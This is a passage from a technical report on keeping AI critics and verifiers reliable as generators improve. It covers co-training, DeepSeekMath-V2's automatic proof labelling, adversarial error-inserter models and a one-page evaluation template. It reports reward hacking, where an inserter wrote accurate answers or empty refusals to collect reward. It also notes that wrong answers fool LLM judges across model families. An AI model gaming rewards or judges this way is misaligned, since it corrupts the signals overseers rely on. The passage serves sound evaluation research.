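The frozen critic also received no training during the run, so part of the gap may come from its having had less training, not from outdated knowledge. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) separates these two causes better. Its evaluator writes yes-or-no criteria for comparing several answers to a question. The researchers trained it on the original generator's answers, used it to improve the generator, and then continued its training on either the old answers or new ones from the improved generator. Training on the new answers helped more, and continuing with the old ones sometimes made the evaluator worse.

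The practical response is to alternate between updating the generator and the critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) does this partly because a stronger generator can use advice that was too difficult for its predecessor. *CineEvolve* (2026), which plans scenes for generated video, refreshes the critic's training examples after every update. The new generator produces storyboards, an outside model diagnoses their faults, and the results replace older examples, keeping the total fixed.

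A fixed total is unnecessarily strict for generation C, since old errors may still be useful for training. Natural errors are scarce, and any of C's 41 that are used for training can no longer test the retrained critic, so the evaluator has to reserve some for testing or find new ones.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 labels new proofs automatically

Expert labels become more expensive as errors become subtler. Shao and colleagues first had their verifier produce several analyses of each proof to help human labellers, then automated the process:

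1. The verifier analyses a proof n times, independently.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, a model makes m further checks of whether the problem is real. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of these checks confirm it.
3. The program looks at the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis found a valid problem, the proof gets a score of 1, meaning complete and rigorous.
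5. In all other cases, the program discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

The method relies on two observations: repeated attempts are more likely to find a flaw, and checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, the method's labels entirely replaced human labels. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks.

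The weakness is in step 4. Suppose n is 16, k is 2, and the checks confirm every real flaw and reject every invented one. If each analysis has a 50% chance of finding a flaw in a faulty proof, the program will almost certainly label the proof faulty. If the chance is only 5%, the program will label it faulty 19% of the time, discard it or send it to an expert 37% of the time, and call it sound 44% of the time. If the verifier can't find the flaw at all, the label is always "sound", however many analyses it makes. Training on that label then rewards the verifier for missing the flaw again.

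Using verifiers from different companies may not solve this. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites a finding that wrong answers that fool one language-model judge also fool judges from other model families.

When errors are rare, the process can also label too many sound outputs as faulty. If it wrongly confirms an invented flaw in just 0.5% of generation C's sound outputs, it will mislabel about 50 of every 10,000, as many as are really faulty. The process could have both problems and still agree closely with experts on a random sample, because nearly all the outputs in the sample would be sound and easy to label. Automatic labels are still useful for training, but the test set needs human labels, including labels on outputs that no run flagged.

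### Training an error inserter against the critic

Another way to keep planted errors difficult is to train the model that inserts them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a game in which one model corrupts correct reasoning steps and another tries to detect the corruption. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses one model both as a "polluter" that corrupts a passage and as a solver that must recover from the corruption.

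In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the inserter needs to keep learning. Their detector looks for claims that a source document doesn't support, and their inserter writes answers containing such claims. They run the detector ten times on each answer. The inserter's reward is the share of runs that miss the unsupported claim, but the reward is zero if all ten miss it.

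The inserter soon learned to write accurate answers, which the detector rarely flagged, and so collected a high reward for "errors" that didn't exist. The researchers then required each answer either to leave out the correct one or to name something that appeared in neither the question nor the source. The inserter began producing refusals and empty replies, so they penalised those too. With both safeguards, 9 of the 10 answers they checked by hand contained a false claim. Without the first safeguard, none did. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for 9 out of 10 runs from 60% to 98%.

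They measured the detector's average F1 score on 11 sets of human-labelled claims. It started at 82.5.

| Inserter | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the detector | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Never updated | 83.3 | 73.6 |

Both rows used the same amount of detector training. Updating the inserter added only a little, under two points in all, but continuing to train on output from an unchanged inserter did serious damage.

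An inserter trained only to produce difficult bugs can drift away from realistic ones. Choi and colleagues found this when they trained one model both to insert bugs and to repair them. Its repairs of realistic bugs improved at first, then got worse, particularly for bugs that people had written or edited. They corrected the drift with a reference set of realistic bugs, rewarding the model for inserting similar ones and mixing the reference bugs into its repair training. On average, the model repaired 25.8% of bugs before any training, 29.1% after training without these two measures, and 36.1% with both. With only one measure, it repaired 29.5% or 30.9%, depending on which was used.

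As few as 50 reference bugs helped the model repair programs, and generation C makes about that many errors in 10,000 outputs. The model repaired 21% of gpt-oss-20b's errors when the references came from all four sources, but 11% when they were all human bugs. A critic for C therefore needs references from C itself. The model received failing tests with each program, so the study measures repair, not whether a critic would notice the bug or leave correct code alone.

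An inserter can also learn to make errors that are more useful for teaching. In one example from *SWE-growth* (2026), a trained inserter produced a bug that a student model fixed in two of four attempts and a stronger teacher fixed in all four. Before the inserter was trained, the teacher had succeeded in only one of four attempts on that project.

None of this exposes the kinds of error that a critic always misses. *Hallucination Self-Play* gives no reward for a false claim that the detector never catches, and Choi and colleagues penalise bugs that the model never repairs. Both rules are reasonable, because an "error" that nobody can find may not be an error, and a model learns little from an impossible task. But they discourage the inserter from producing the errors that an evaluator most needs to find, so evaluators still need to sample outputs that the critic did not flag.

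### A one-page report for each upgrade

The entries below use the results for generation C, with the flagging threshold unchanged from generation B. Text in square brackets is for the evaluator to fill in.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Generator | Generation C, [exact version and dates]; 10,000 ordinary outputs |
| Critic | [Exact version, prompt and computing per output] |
| What counts as an error | [Unit, severity cut-off and tasks] |
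| Base rate | 0.5% (0.4% to 1.0%) |
| Recall on natural errors | 81% (43% to 96%), from 40 catches and 1 miss in 1,000 unflagged outputs |
| Recall on planted errors | 80% (72% to 88%); wrong facts 95%, faulty reasoning 83%, overlooked instructions 72% |
| Recall on generation B's errors | 80% (74% to 85%), from 160 of 200; unchanged |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% (4.6% to 5.4%); [nitpicks and invented errors separately] |
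| Threshold | Flag if the probability of an error exceeds about 1.3%, which suits a miss 73 times as bad as a false alarm |
| Measured precision | 7.4% (5.5% to 10%) |
| Projected precision | 3% if the base rate is 0.2%; 14% if it is 1% |
| Stricter alternative | Flag above 9.1%: 26 correct flags and 72 false alarms per 10,000 outputs |
| Not measured | Recall on severe errors; types of error that never appeared in the natural sample |
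| Origin of test items | [Who or what planted each error, which critic screened it, and which natural errors went into training] |
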